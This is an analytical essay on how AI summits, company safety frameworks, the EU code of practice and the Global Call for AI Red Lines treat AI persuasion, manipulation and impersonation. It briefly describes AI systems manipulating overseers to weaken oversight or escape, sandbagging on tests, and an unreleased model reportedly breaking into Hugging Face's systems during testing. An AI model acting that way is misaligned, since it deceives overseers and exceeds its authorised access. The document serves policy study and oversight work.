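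The ministers' wording goes further than Beijing's deception clause in some respects. Suppose a model flatters a network administrator into giving it wider access than it should have. The Beijing clause would not apply, because the administrator is neither a designer nor a regulator and may have no false beliefs about how dangerous the model is. The ministers' wording would apply, because the model has used manipulation to weaken human oversight. It could even cover an AI that manipulates a member of the public into renting a server for it, though the ministers' concern would be with the AI's escape rather than with the person manipulated.

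Disinformation and deceptive content, which the governments had raised at Bletchley, appear in neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. People were still talking about them, though. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) mentioned warnings from critics, activists and governments about fake news that manipulates voters and about deepfakes of politicians.

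Ministers at the Seoul summit promised to help identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". Because of that proviso, these would not have been red lines in the strict sense, although Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported in its headline that the countries would "set red lines on AI risk". The only example the ministers worked out in any detail was a model that gives meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which publicised the agreement, gave the same example.

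### Thresholds of the companies' own choosing

On 21 May, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, had signed a set of voluntary commitments. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. "In the extreme", a company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model.

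That last promise is close to a red line, but each company could set its own. The commitments do not list any risks that a framework must cover, and they mention neither weapons nor manipulation. A company could meet them whether or not it decided that persuasion was a severe risk. Over the next two years, companies reached different conclusions.

The commitments nevertheless gave companies some reason to set thresholds for weapons rather than persuasion. Thresholds had to align with any relevant international agreements that a company's home government had joined. The ministers in Seoul cited treaties and a UN Security Council resolution covering chemical and biological weapons, but nothing comparable existed for persuasion. It also had to be possible to assess whether a model had reached a threshold. This is hard for weapons, but an evaluator can at least try to determine whether a model's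 instructions would work. For persuasion, the company would first have to decide how much influence over whom was too much, and then find an ethical way to measure it.

The companies made one pledge about fakes, which was to develop and deploy ways for users to "understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". This would help with a cloned voice or a faked video, but it does not cover text, so a chatbot could still claim in writing to be human. It also covers only users, not the victim of a fraudulent phone call. The pledge is one of several "best practices", alongside security testing and research on societal risks. No threshold depends on it, so a company that neglected it would break its promise but would not have to withhold a model.

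### A single sentence in Paris

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed its statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign, Business Standard reported, even though Britain had started the summits.

On deception, the signatories said only that they would "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue their work on AI transparency. Information integrity roughly means that people can rely on the information around them. The signatories thus returned to a concern about the public that was absent at Seoul, but in vaguer terms than those used at Bletchley, and they did not say who is deceiving whom or by what means. "AI transparency" might include telling people that they are talking to a machine, or it might just mean publishing technical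 details about models.

The Paris statement omits the Seoul ministers' concern about systems that evade oversight by manipulation. It also omits the shared thresholds, although the ministers had hoped to develop proposals in time for Paris. Instead, it takes note of the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

### Did these texts ignore the public?

Participants in the Bletchley discussions were concerned about harm to ordinary people as well as loss of control. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several attendees expected people to use AI models to interfere with elections in the near future and wanted action to reduce the risk. Others were concerned about AI spreading false narratives and damaging individuals' credibility. Some suggested that such societal risks might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy.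 Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but they recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing.

Some of the work on the public's behalf was also happening elsewhere. The Chair's Summary mentions a G7 programme with specific action on disinformation and election integrity, and the Council of Europe's negotiations on its AI treaty. It was reasonable for a summit on frontier AI not to duplicate all of this. But neither effort involved drawing up a list of things AI systems must never do, so manipulation of the public was left out of the discussions where red lines were being developed.

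The scientists clearly did not mean that anything missing from the Beijing list was acceptable, so the list was not a decision to permit mass manipulation. But its openness is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they had said they would add to the list and then added no new lines at the next dialogue. There were plenty of suggestions. Around the time of the Seoul summit, Concordia AI urged the international community to define concrete red lines and recommended two sources for them, the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concern about large-scale disinformation, and the five lines from Beijing. The Seoul ministers took up something like Beijing's concern with deception but not Bletchley's concern with disinformation.

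The criticism is strongest on impersonation. From the Ditchley statement to the Paris one, neither the summit texts nor the first three IDAIS statements require an AI system to disclose that it is a machine. The closest provision is the companies' pledge on audio and visual content. Yet such a rule would have been easier to write than most of the Beijing red lines, as Toby Walsh had shown in 2016, and the EU was putting a version of it into law.

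Stuart Russell, who signed the Beijing statement, co-wrote a World Economic Forum article a year later that cited the statement as a source of a similar idea. The article kept the statement's red lines on self-replication, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and added a rule against impersonating a human.

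## Persuasion as a measured capability in company and EU rules, 2023 to 2026

The companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety thresholds could choose which dangers the thresholds would cover. OpenAI already had one for persuasion but dropped it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added one for manipulation five months later. The EU's code of practice and a framework from Shanghai also treat manipulation as a dangerous model capability. Drafters of a red line on manipulation could therefore set a capability threshold instead of banning uses. However, the existing manipulation thresholds are vaguer than those for weapons, and most let a developer release a model that has crossed them once adequate safeguards are in place.

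### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. The framework tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through anything a model writes or says. The definition does not distinguish fair methods from unfair ones, so a model that persuaded people honestly could have scored as high as one that lied.

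OpenAI graded a model by the quality of human persuasion it could reproduce at almost no cost. Persuading people well usually takes a lot of work, such as a long conversation on a doorstep or a highly polished podcast. A model that can match a given kind of human effort can repeat it endlessly, so it may be dangerous even if it is no more persuasive than a human. OpenAI compared a medium-risk model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

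| Level | How persuasive the model's output is | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Such articles are common already and have little impact |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would help biased journalists, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scammers |
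| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a superhuman threat, useful for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI scored each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing one only if that score was high or below. A model that scored high without safeguards could still be released if safeguards lowered its score to medium, for example by making it reliably refuse to write propaganda or by limiting access to trusted customers.

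The most important boundary lay between medium and high, and nobody knew how to find it. Researchers can compare a chatbot's essay with an op-ed, but it is much less clear who counts as a country-wide change agent, and researchers can't recruit enough of them for a control group. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds in all four categories were speculative, but in the other three, the high level at least described a task that an evaluator could give to a model, such as finding a serious flaw in well-defended software.

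### What OpenAI's tests could show

OpenAI reported its results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. For GPT-4o, in August 2024, it compared the model's political articles and chats with articles by professional human writers. The AI versions were more persuasive than the human articles in three of twelve cases, but not overall. OpenAI judged that the model's text barely reached medium risk, while its voice remained low risk.

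A later test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Models wrote replies to old posts, and human raters compared them with replies written by people. OpenAI's o1 models did better than roughly 80 to 90 percent of the human replies, and the company reserved the word "superhuman" for results above the 95th percentile. The raters, who were not the original posters, judged how persuasive each argument looked, and nobody checked whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

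Some other tests used no human participants. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another to hand over money. GPT-4.5 got a payment from GPT-4o in 57 percent of attempts, often by asking for a very small sum. Such a test costs little and harms nobody, but the result depends heavily on how easily GPT-4o is persuaded, and a model that scores higher might simply have learned what works on other chatbots.

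None of this could have supported a confident rating of "high". By April 2025 OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), but that rating did not prevent release. The persuasion category restrained OpenAI once, in February 2025, when the company kept the model behind its "deep research" tool out of its programming interface, which lets other companies build on its models, while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. Its rules did not require this, so the delay reflected caution about the tests more than any threshold the model had crossed.

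### Persuasion leaves the framework

Two months later the category was gone. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a capability must now create a risk that meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
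- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is "net new", so nobody could bring it about in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it fails. It most likely fails on severity. A chatbot that swung a national election would seriously harm the country without necessarily killing anyone or destroying property, and the definition of severe harm does not cover damage to democracy as such. Persuasion may also fail the fifth criterion, because it tends to work slowly and its victims can sometimes change their minds back. Long before 2021, a troll farm could also do much of what a medium-level model does, though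 at greater expense.

These objections are strong against medium-level persuasion but weak against the critical level that OpenAI itself had described. A model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests would clearly be new. It could presumably persuade an official to hand over control of something dangerous, which might kill a very large number of people, and people might not get a chance to reconsider. Measurability is the only criterion that critical-level persuasion would still struggle to meet. OpenAI could reasonably have moved persuasion to its new list of research categories, which is for capabilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously but might track later. It put nuclear weapons there, partly because it cannot study them properly outside a classified setting.

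Parts of the old persuasion category ended up on that list. In 2023, OpenAI's persuasion category included tests for deception and "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving up access or information. The new version puts social engineering under long-range autonomy, as a step a model might take in a cyberattack, and deception under "undermining safeguards". A third research category, "sandbagging", covers models that perform differently in tests than in real use. All three matter to OpenAI because they could help a model do some other severe harm or hide its ability to do it. The scientists in Beijing made much the same choice in 2024, when their red line on deception protected designers and regulators but not the public.

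OpenAI relies on other rules for persuasion of the public. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying with its tools. The company also looks for influence operations among its customers and shuts them down. It supports technical standards that record where content came from, and it backed bills on the subject in Florida and California. In effect, it replaced a capability threshold with use prohibitions and some rules on behaviour, so no level of persuasive ability now delays a model's release by itself.

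Fortune (2025) reported that some critics had singled out the removal of the persuasion category. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told the magazine that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He thinks OpenAI had in mind mundane and reversible harms, such as more spam and propaganda, and he does not expect the threat to remain limited to these as models improve.

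OpenAI argues that many of the problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This has some merit, because one company's threshold does not affect a rival's model, whereas a good standard for labelling content helps whichever model produced it. But a threshold would not have hindered such measures, so this is a reason to add them, not to drop the tests. OpenAI could also have kept measuring persuasion without basing any decisions on the score. It promised to keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, but its criteria for release no longer depend on the findings.

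The framework may change again, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. Its reasons concerned hacking rather than persuasion. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during testing, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks.

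OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. Reaching the highest level on OpenAI's scale therefore delays a model and raises its cost but does not forbid it. There is no reason to think that a critical level for persuasion would have been stricter.

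### Google DeepMind adds a level, Anthropic does not

Google DeepMind introduced its own threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company calls such a threshold a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. The version in force since April 2026, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation.

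A model reaches the manipulation level if, in specific high-stakes situations, it can "systematically and substantially change" what the people who talk to it believe and do. This must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition excludes a model that only occasionally talks someone into a bad investment, because the effect is not systematic. It also excludes a model that changes what people think about a referendum without affecting whether or how they vote, because their behaviour stays the same. A model that is very good at selling shoes does not qualify either, because the stakes are low.

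Google DeepMind classes this level under misuse, by which it means people exploiting a model's abilities to cause harm. It is therefore not enough that a model does harm by manipulating people of its own accord. A companion chatbot that learned to make its users dependent because this kept them talking would fit the category poorly, although it might well demonstrate the relevant capability. The framework deals separately with models that could evade human oversight. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind has separated deception of the public from deception of overseers, but it has kept a threshold for each.

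Deciding whether a model has reached the level requires experiments with people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a three-phase method. Researchers first record participants' views on a topic. They then randomly assign participants to a version without AI, a conversation with a model that has explicit instructions to steer them, or a conversation in which the steering is not explicit. Finally, they measure participants' attitudes again, give them an opportunity to act on those attitudes, and explain the experiment. The framework counts only harm beyond what would have happened anyway, so researchers need the group without AI because people may change their minds just by reading about a subject.

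Akbulut and colleagues used this method and showed that the frequency of manipulative tactics poorly predicts their effect. Google DeepMind was therefore right to define its level by what happens to people rather than by the tactics a model uses. The remaining difficulty is that the experiments measure effects far smaller than harm at severe scale, such as a participant changing their mind about a policy or giving away a few pounds. Somebody still has to estimate how much worse the effects would be with millions of users, real money and a hostile government giving the instructions, because no experiment measures that. The company labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company found that the model had not reached the level.

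Before a model reaches the critical level, it should cross an "alert threshold", which warns that it may reach that level before the next full assessment. The company then analyses the risk and plans a response. For a model at the critical level, it develops safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and suspension of abusive accounts, then tests them and writes a safety case. An internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before anyone outside the company can use the model. The company may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if that body finds the risk would be acceptable even from a model at the critical level. Google DeepMind does not require this review for internal use or further development.

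The level is therefore a condition on release rather than a ban, and the condition is flexible. When judging acceptable risk, Google DeepMind may consider whether a competitor already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. If every company follows this reasoning, the least careful one sets the standard, even though the reasoning makes sense for each company individually. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, also criticises the framework for not saying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

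For manipulation, Google DeepMind also recommends securing the model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, the same level of security it recommends for weapons and cyberattacks. It explains that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that societies can defend themselves against it, so stronger security would not be worth the loss of innovation. OpenAI had used similar factors, the speed and reversibility of harm, among its criteria for whether to track a risk at all. Google DeepMind uses them only to decide how much protection the model needs, which seems more sensible.

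Google DeepMind's April 2026 update added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. The company created one for weapons and one for models that might evade oversight, but none for manipulation. This is a pity, because manipulation probably causes a good deal of harm that is well short of severe, and the company already has a method for detecting it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's capability thresholds, has none for persuasion. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be risky but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. It kept thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, and its 2026 overhaul does not appear to have added one for persuasion. For manipulation by its customers, Anthropic relies on its usage policy, which forbids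 influence operations. OpenAI has held a similar position since 2025, but for a different reason, as it thought persuasion did not meet its definition of a severe risk.

### Harmful manipulation in the EU's code of practice

European law has since made it harder for these companies to leave manipulation out. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and in July 2025 the EU published a code of practice explaining how to comply. The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

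The code defines harmful manipulation as enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, for example through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake. The drafters were especially concerned about long exchanges in which people do not notice the influence or could not reasonably detect it. The definition covers the kind of case that Article 5 of the Act handles worst, a campaign that sways an election but is not likely to cause significant harm to any particular person or group. Under the code, the developer has to consider before release whether its model would make such a campaign much easier.

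This part of the code requires each signatory to work out how its model could contribute to the risk, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Each signatory also has to define risk tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. The code sets no industry-wide level of persuasive ability. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies based mainly on this part of the code, with a section for the tiers. A signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable once safeguards are in place. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. Crossing a tier means more work for the signatory, but the model can still be released if the remaining risk is acceptable.

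Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider may show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now request information, demand access to a model or have one recalled. The EU's rules are the only capability rules discussed here that a regulator can enforce, although the Commission would mostly be checking thresholds that companies had written for themselves.

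Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice, which meant that OpenAI had to address manipulation again, three months after dropping the subject. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while a separate new document would show how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. Harmful manipulation appears only in the new document.

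OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers each, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For harmful manipulation, it has only a paragraph describing the company's approach as exploratory. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is "still in the early stages" of finding a way to assess this one. The code lets signatories use something other than tiers where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four risks it names, including harmful manipulation. On a plain reading, OpenAI has not yet done what it committed to do by signing the code.

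Its defence is that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. The argument is fairly strong here, because a propaganda campaign's success depends on how many accounts its organisers control, whom they target and how they spread the material. A laboratory test of one conversation doesn't measure any of these. A company that monitors its customers' activity may notice a thousand accounts asking for variations on the same post.

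But monitoring only helps while the company runs the model itself, so it does not help if somebody steals the weights or if people run an openly released model on their own computers. It also begins only after a campaign has started. And the code covers more than influence operations. A model that is unusually good at winning over one minister in a long private conversation might leave very little for a monitor to notice, whereas an experiment like Google DeepMind's could give some warning of the ability. The code presumably asks for both methods because they catch different things.

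OpenAI's wording has also shifted back towards how people use a model, and the company appears to apply the code's capability rule as a rule about customers. Its definition of harmful manipulation gives examples of what people might do with a model, such as election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The definition reflects the code's concern with a model's enhanced ability to persuade and deceive mainly in the phrase "use of model capabilities".

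### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, comes closest to a red line on persuasive ability. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each risk, with one pair covering persuasion and manipulation. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks a risk that the framework classes as intolerable, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development, deployment or both.

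OpenAI's framework also calls for a halt to development at its critical levels, but it no longer has a critical level for persuasion. Google DeepMind requires only safeguards and a review at its manipulation level. Crossing the Shanghai red line still leads only to a suspension, which a developer could presumably lift after reducing the risk. The Shanghai framework is a proposal for developers to adopt, and no regulator enforces it.

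The laboratory tested a range of Chinese and Western models against the lines and published the results the same month. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, and most stayed below it for self-replication and strategic deception. But most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at influencing people. A second round of tests, in early 2026, measured how well newer models could persuade other models. This method has the same weakness as OpenAI's con-artist test.

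By the Shanghai laboratory's measure, persuasion was the ability on which ordinary commercial models had most clearly passed the warning stage, which counts against the idea that it is a remote or speculative danger compared with hacking. The result may partly reflect where the laboratory set its yellow line, since a low bar for persuasion would have the same effect and the lines for different risks have no common scale. But OpenAI had also rated models as medium risk for persuasion in its own tests before it stopped scoring that ability.

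It is also unclear what a controlled release would mean for many of these models. Several of the Chinese ones had open weights, so anyone could download them and remove any safeguards. A yellow line can lead the developer of the next model to be more careful, but once thousands of people have copied a persuasive model, the only rules that can still apply are those on how people use it.

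## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

On 22 September 2025, the day Google DeepMind published its threshold for harmful manipulation, a much broader group asked governments to agree on red lines for AI. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The signatories named manipulation as a danger but did not say what governments should forbid. At launch, the campaign's website gave some examples, but only one, AI posing as human, dealt with deceiving the public.

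The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley ran the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by launch day, according to its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They included several of the scientists behind the Beijing red lines, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Signatories from outside computer science included Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia; the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu; and a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog. Yuval Noah Harari, who two years earlier had wanted to jail people who make bots pose as humans, also signed.

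Some signatories worked at the companies that an agreement would restrain. They included OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. They signed as individuals. The campaign's website lists none of these three companies as a signatory organisation, though it does list the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The signatories wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines already in operation and "robust enforcement mechanisms" in place. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website describes a slower route. States might endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and refine them through a UN consultation in Geneva in July. By December, the UN General Assembly might take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states might open talks on a treaty. Even on this schedule, negotiations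 would only just have been starting when the letter's deadline passed. In late November 2026, the UN Secretary-General was still asking countries to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### What the signatories signed

The four-paragraph letter warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen risks such as "widespread disinformation" and "large-scale manipulation of individuals including children". It then calls for red lines against "universally unacceptable risks", but doesn't specify which of the listed risks it means. Not every listed risk implies a red line, because the list also includes mass unemployment, and none of the campaign's example red lines would prohibit AI from putting people out of work.

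The letter's second paragraph says that some advanced systems have already shown "deceptive and harmful behavior" while people are giving them more freedom to act. It then warns that humans may find it harder to keep control, which suggests deception of overseers more than of the public. But the letter does not say whom the systems deceived, and it proposes no rule on either kind of deception.

The Call's only indication of what the red lines should contain is that they should build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all advanced developers are accountable to "shared thresholds". The companies' commitments would have been an awkward starting point, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had three different policies on manipulation, and none of them had a threshold for passing as human.

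The organisers chose general wording to get more signatures. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director and one of the lead organisers, wrote that they had hesitated over whether to mention human extinction, but decided not to centre the letter on it because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which early signatories had told them was more concrete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote on the day of the letter's release that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" and had a different view of what current models do, but signed because "we have let too much slide".

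### Eight examples on the website

The examples of red lines are in a list of questions and answers on the campaign's website, not in the letter. Arthur Grimonpont drafted the answers and three colleagues revised them, according to the organisers' launch-day post on the forum LessWrong, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*. According to the website, the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. Signing the letter therefore did not mean that Hinton or Robinson endorsed a rule on impersonation.

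The campaign did not quite endorse the specific red lines either. In its launch post, and still on its website, it states that it "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. The same passage introduces the examples as boundaries that "can command broad international consensus". That is a strong claim for the impersonation example, since the website lists nobody who has agreed to it.

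The campaign has changed the list of examples since the launch, but two early sources show what was on it. Computerworld's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* covered most of the examples and quoted several. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pasted part of the list into a comment that autumn. Together they give eight examples, which the website divides into uses of AI and behaviours by AI.

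| Example | Heading | What it would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Giving AI systems launch authority or critical command decisions |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Deploying or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Human impersonation | Use | Using or deploying AI that makes its users think it is human and does not disclose that it is AI |
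| Malicious cyber use | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying AI that helps people develop such weapons |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Deploying AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation |
| Termination | Behaviour | Developing AI that people could not shut down at once if they lost control of it |

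The campaign almost certainly added two entries to the list later, on children's safety and superhuman persuasion. They immediately follow human impersonation in the current list, but Habryka's copy goes from human impersonation straight to cyberattacks, and Computerworld mentioned neither entry.

At launch, the signatories warned about mass manipulation, but none of the campaign's example red lines prohibited it. The same gap appears in the press release, which describes recent cases of "AI-driven delusion and suicide" as early glimpses of greater dangers. A rule against AI posing as human would not have helped in these cases, because people who become delusional over months of talking to a chatbot usually know that it is a chatbot.

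The list also differs from the one scientists had signed in Beijing eighteen months earlier. The campaign kept self-replication, weapons and cyberattacks, and added impersonation, as the World Economic Forum article had done in March. It left out power seeking and the deception of designers and regulators, although the organisers were plainly still worried about AI escaping human control. The new list therefore aimed to protect the public from deception, rather than designers and regulators.

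### The impersonation example, phrase by phrase

The rule would apply to "use and deployment". A firm that puts a chatbot on its website deploys it, and someone who sets a bot to flirt with strangers on a dating site uses it. Unlike the example on termination, the rule does not cover development, so a laboratory could build a system that passes as human without breaking the rule until someone used or deployed it. The rule also has no exception for research, so a psychologist who lets volunteers chat with an undisclosed bot and tells them the truth afterwards would arguably be in breach.

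The rule applies to AI systems that "deceive users". Although the example is on the list of uses, this phrase covers what the system does, whether or not anyone told it to. The use version in the OECD.AI article applies only when somebody directs a system to impersonate a person. The campaign's wording is better on this point because it makes a company responsible for a help-desk bot that claims to be human without being told to. But the company that trained the underlying model might not be responsible, unless supplying a model to other firms counts as deploying it.

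"Deceive" can refer to an intention or to a result. A regulator would need to judge by the result, since a chatbot's intentions are hard to prove. The website doesn't specify how many users the system must mislead. If one is enough, almost any fluent chatbot could break the rule. If it has to be most of them, the rule would do little to protect people who are easily confused. The example doesn't require harm, which makes it far broader than the EU's ban on manipulation.

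The choice of "users" is probably an accident, but it matters a great deal because, read strictly, it excludes the victim of a telephone fraud, where the fraudster is the one using the voice tool. Harari's imaginary citizen, who spends an evening arguing about abortion with a bot, is a user of the social network but perhaps not of the AI system. The organisers surely meant to protect both, and a court might well read the text that way, but the word "people" would have been safer. The deceived person must also be "interacting with" the system, so the rule does not cover somebody who only reads a fake eyewitness account.

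The rule applies only if the user believes that the other party is "a human", whether the system copies a real person or invents one. It therefore does not protect a person whose face or voice has been copied unless the user is also fooled.

The last condition is that the system does not disclose its "AI nature". On a literal reading, a deployer breaks the rule only if users hold a false belief and the system has not disclosed what it is. When disclosure works, hardly any users hold the false belief, so the condition matters mostly when disclosure has failed. The notice may have been on page nine of the terms of service, or the user may be a small child or have dementia, as in Toby Walsh's examples from 2016. The condition then protects the deployer rather than the user. The example does not specify how clear the disclosure must be, when the system must make it, or whether once is enough.

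### A singer, a help desk and a companion

If a political party clones a famous singer's voice without her permission and uses it to telephone voters, it does not break the rule as long as each call opens with a plain statement that the voice is artificial, because the voters then know they are talking to a machine. The singer would need some other law to pursue her grievance. This is defensible, since the rule is about deceiving the listener, though the label "human impersonation" might lead her to expect more protection. If the party drops the opening statement, it deceives the voters, but a regulator would still have to argue that people who answer the phone are "users".

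A company might run a customer-service bot called Emma that never says it is an AI. Most customers assume that Emma is a person, and nobody asks. This would clearly breach the World Economic Forum's duty to disclose. Under the campaign's wording, the company could argue that Emma said nothing false and that the customers drew their own conclusions. The regulator would probably win, because the reference to disclosure suggests that the drafters meant to cover silence, and because a human name is itself somewhat misleading. But the regulator would still need evidence of what customers believed, and customers who guessed that Emma was an AI would not count. A simple duty to disclose avoids both the dispute over silence and the need for this evidence.

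The third case is a companion app whose character says it is human when a user asks. This is the clearest breach of the three if the app has never told users that the character is AI. More often, though, the company will have advertised the app as AI. A user who knew this when she signed up may wonder three months later whether a person has taken over the conversation, ask, and believe the character when it says it is real. The company can point to its earlier notice and say that it never hid the system's nature. A sensible regulator would treat the denial as cancelling the notice, but the example doesn't specify this. The behaviour version in the OECD.AI article resolves the problem because it forbids a system to claim to be a real person at all.

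Two changes that need no new science would resolve most of these difficulties. The rule could protect "people" instead of "users", and it could require a system to say that it is an AI at the start of a conversation and again whenever someone sincerely asks.

### Impersonation in the headlines

Many journalists gave impersonation as an example of a red line. The press release contains no examples and does not mention impersonation, so they must have got it from the website or the organisers. The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* opened with two examples of things AI should never do, impersonating a human being and replicating itself. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gave lethal weapons and impersonating a human as examples of banned uses. A story from the news agency AFP, published in The Star as *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders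 gather at UN*, included "impersonating people" in a longer list.

This coverage, which Segerie put at some 300 media mentions, must have reached far more people than the website's questions and answers. The three short versions also changed the rule by leaving out disclosure. If AI may never impersonate people, the party that cloned the singer's voice is in breach even though it told every voter it had done so. AFP's phrase could also mean imitating particular people. Computerworld, writing for companies that might have to comply, was more careful and quoted the disclosure condition.

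AFP also described red lines in general as bans on uses, omitting the campaign's second category. That description is accurate for impersonation, which the website lists as a use, but it makes little sense for self-replication, where the fear is that an AI system will copy itself without anyone using it to do so.

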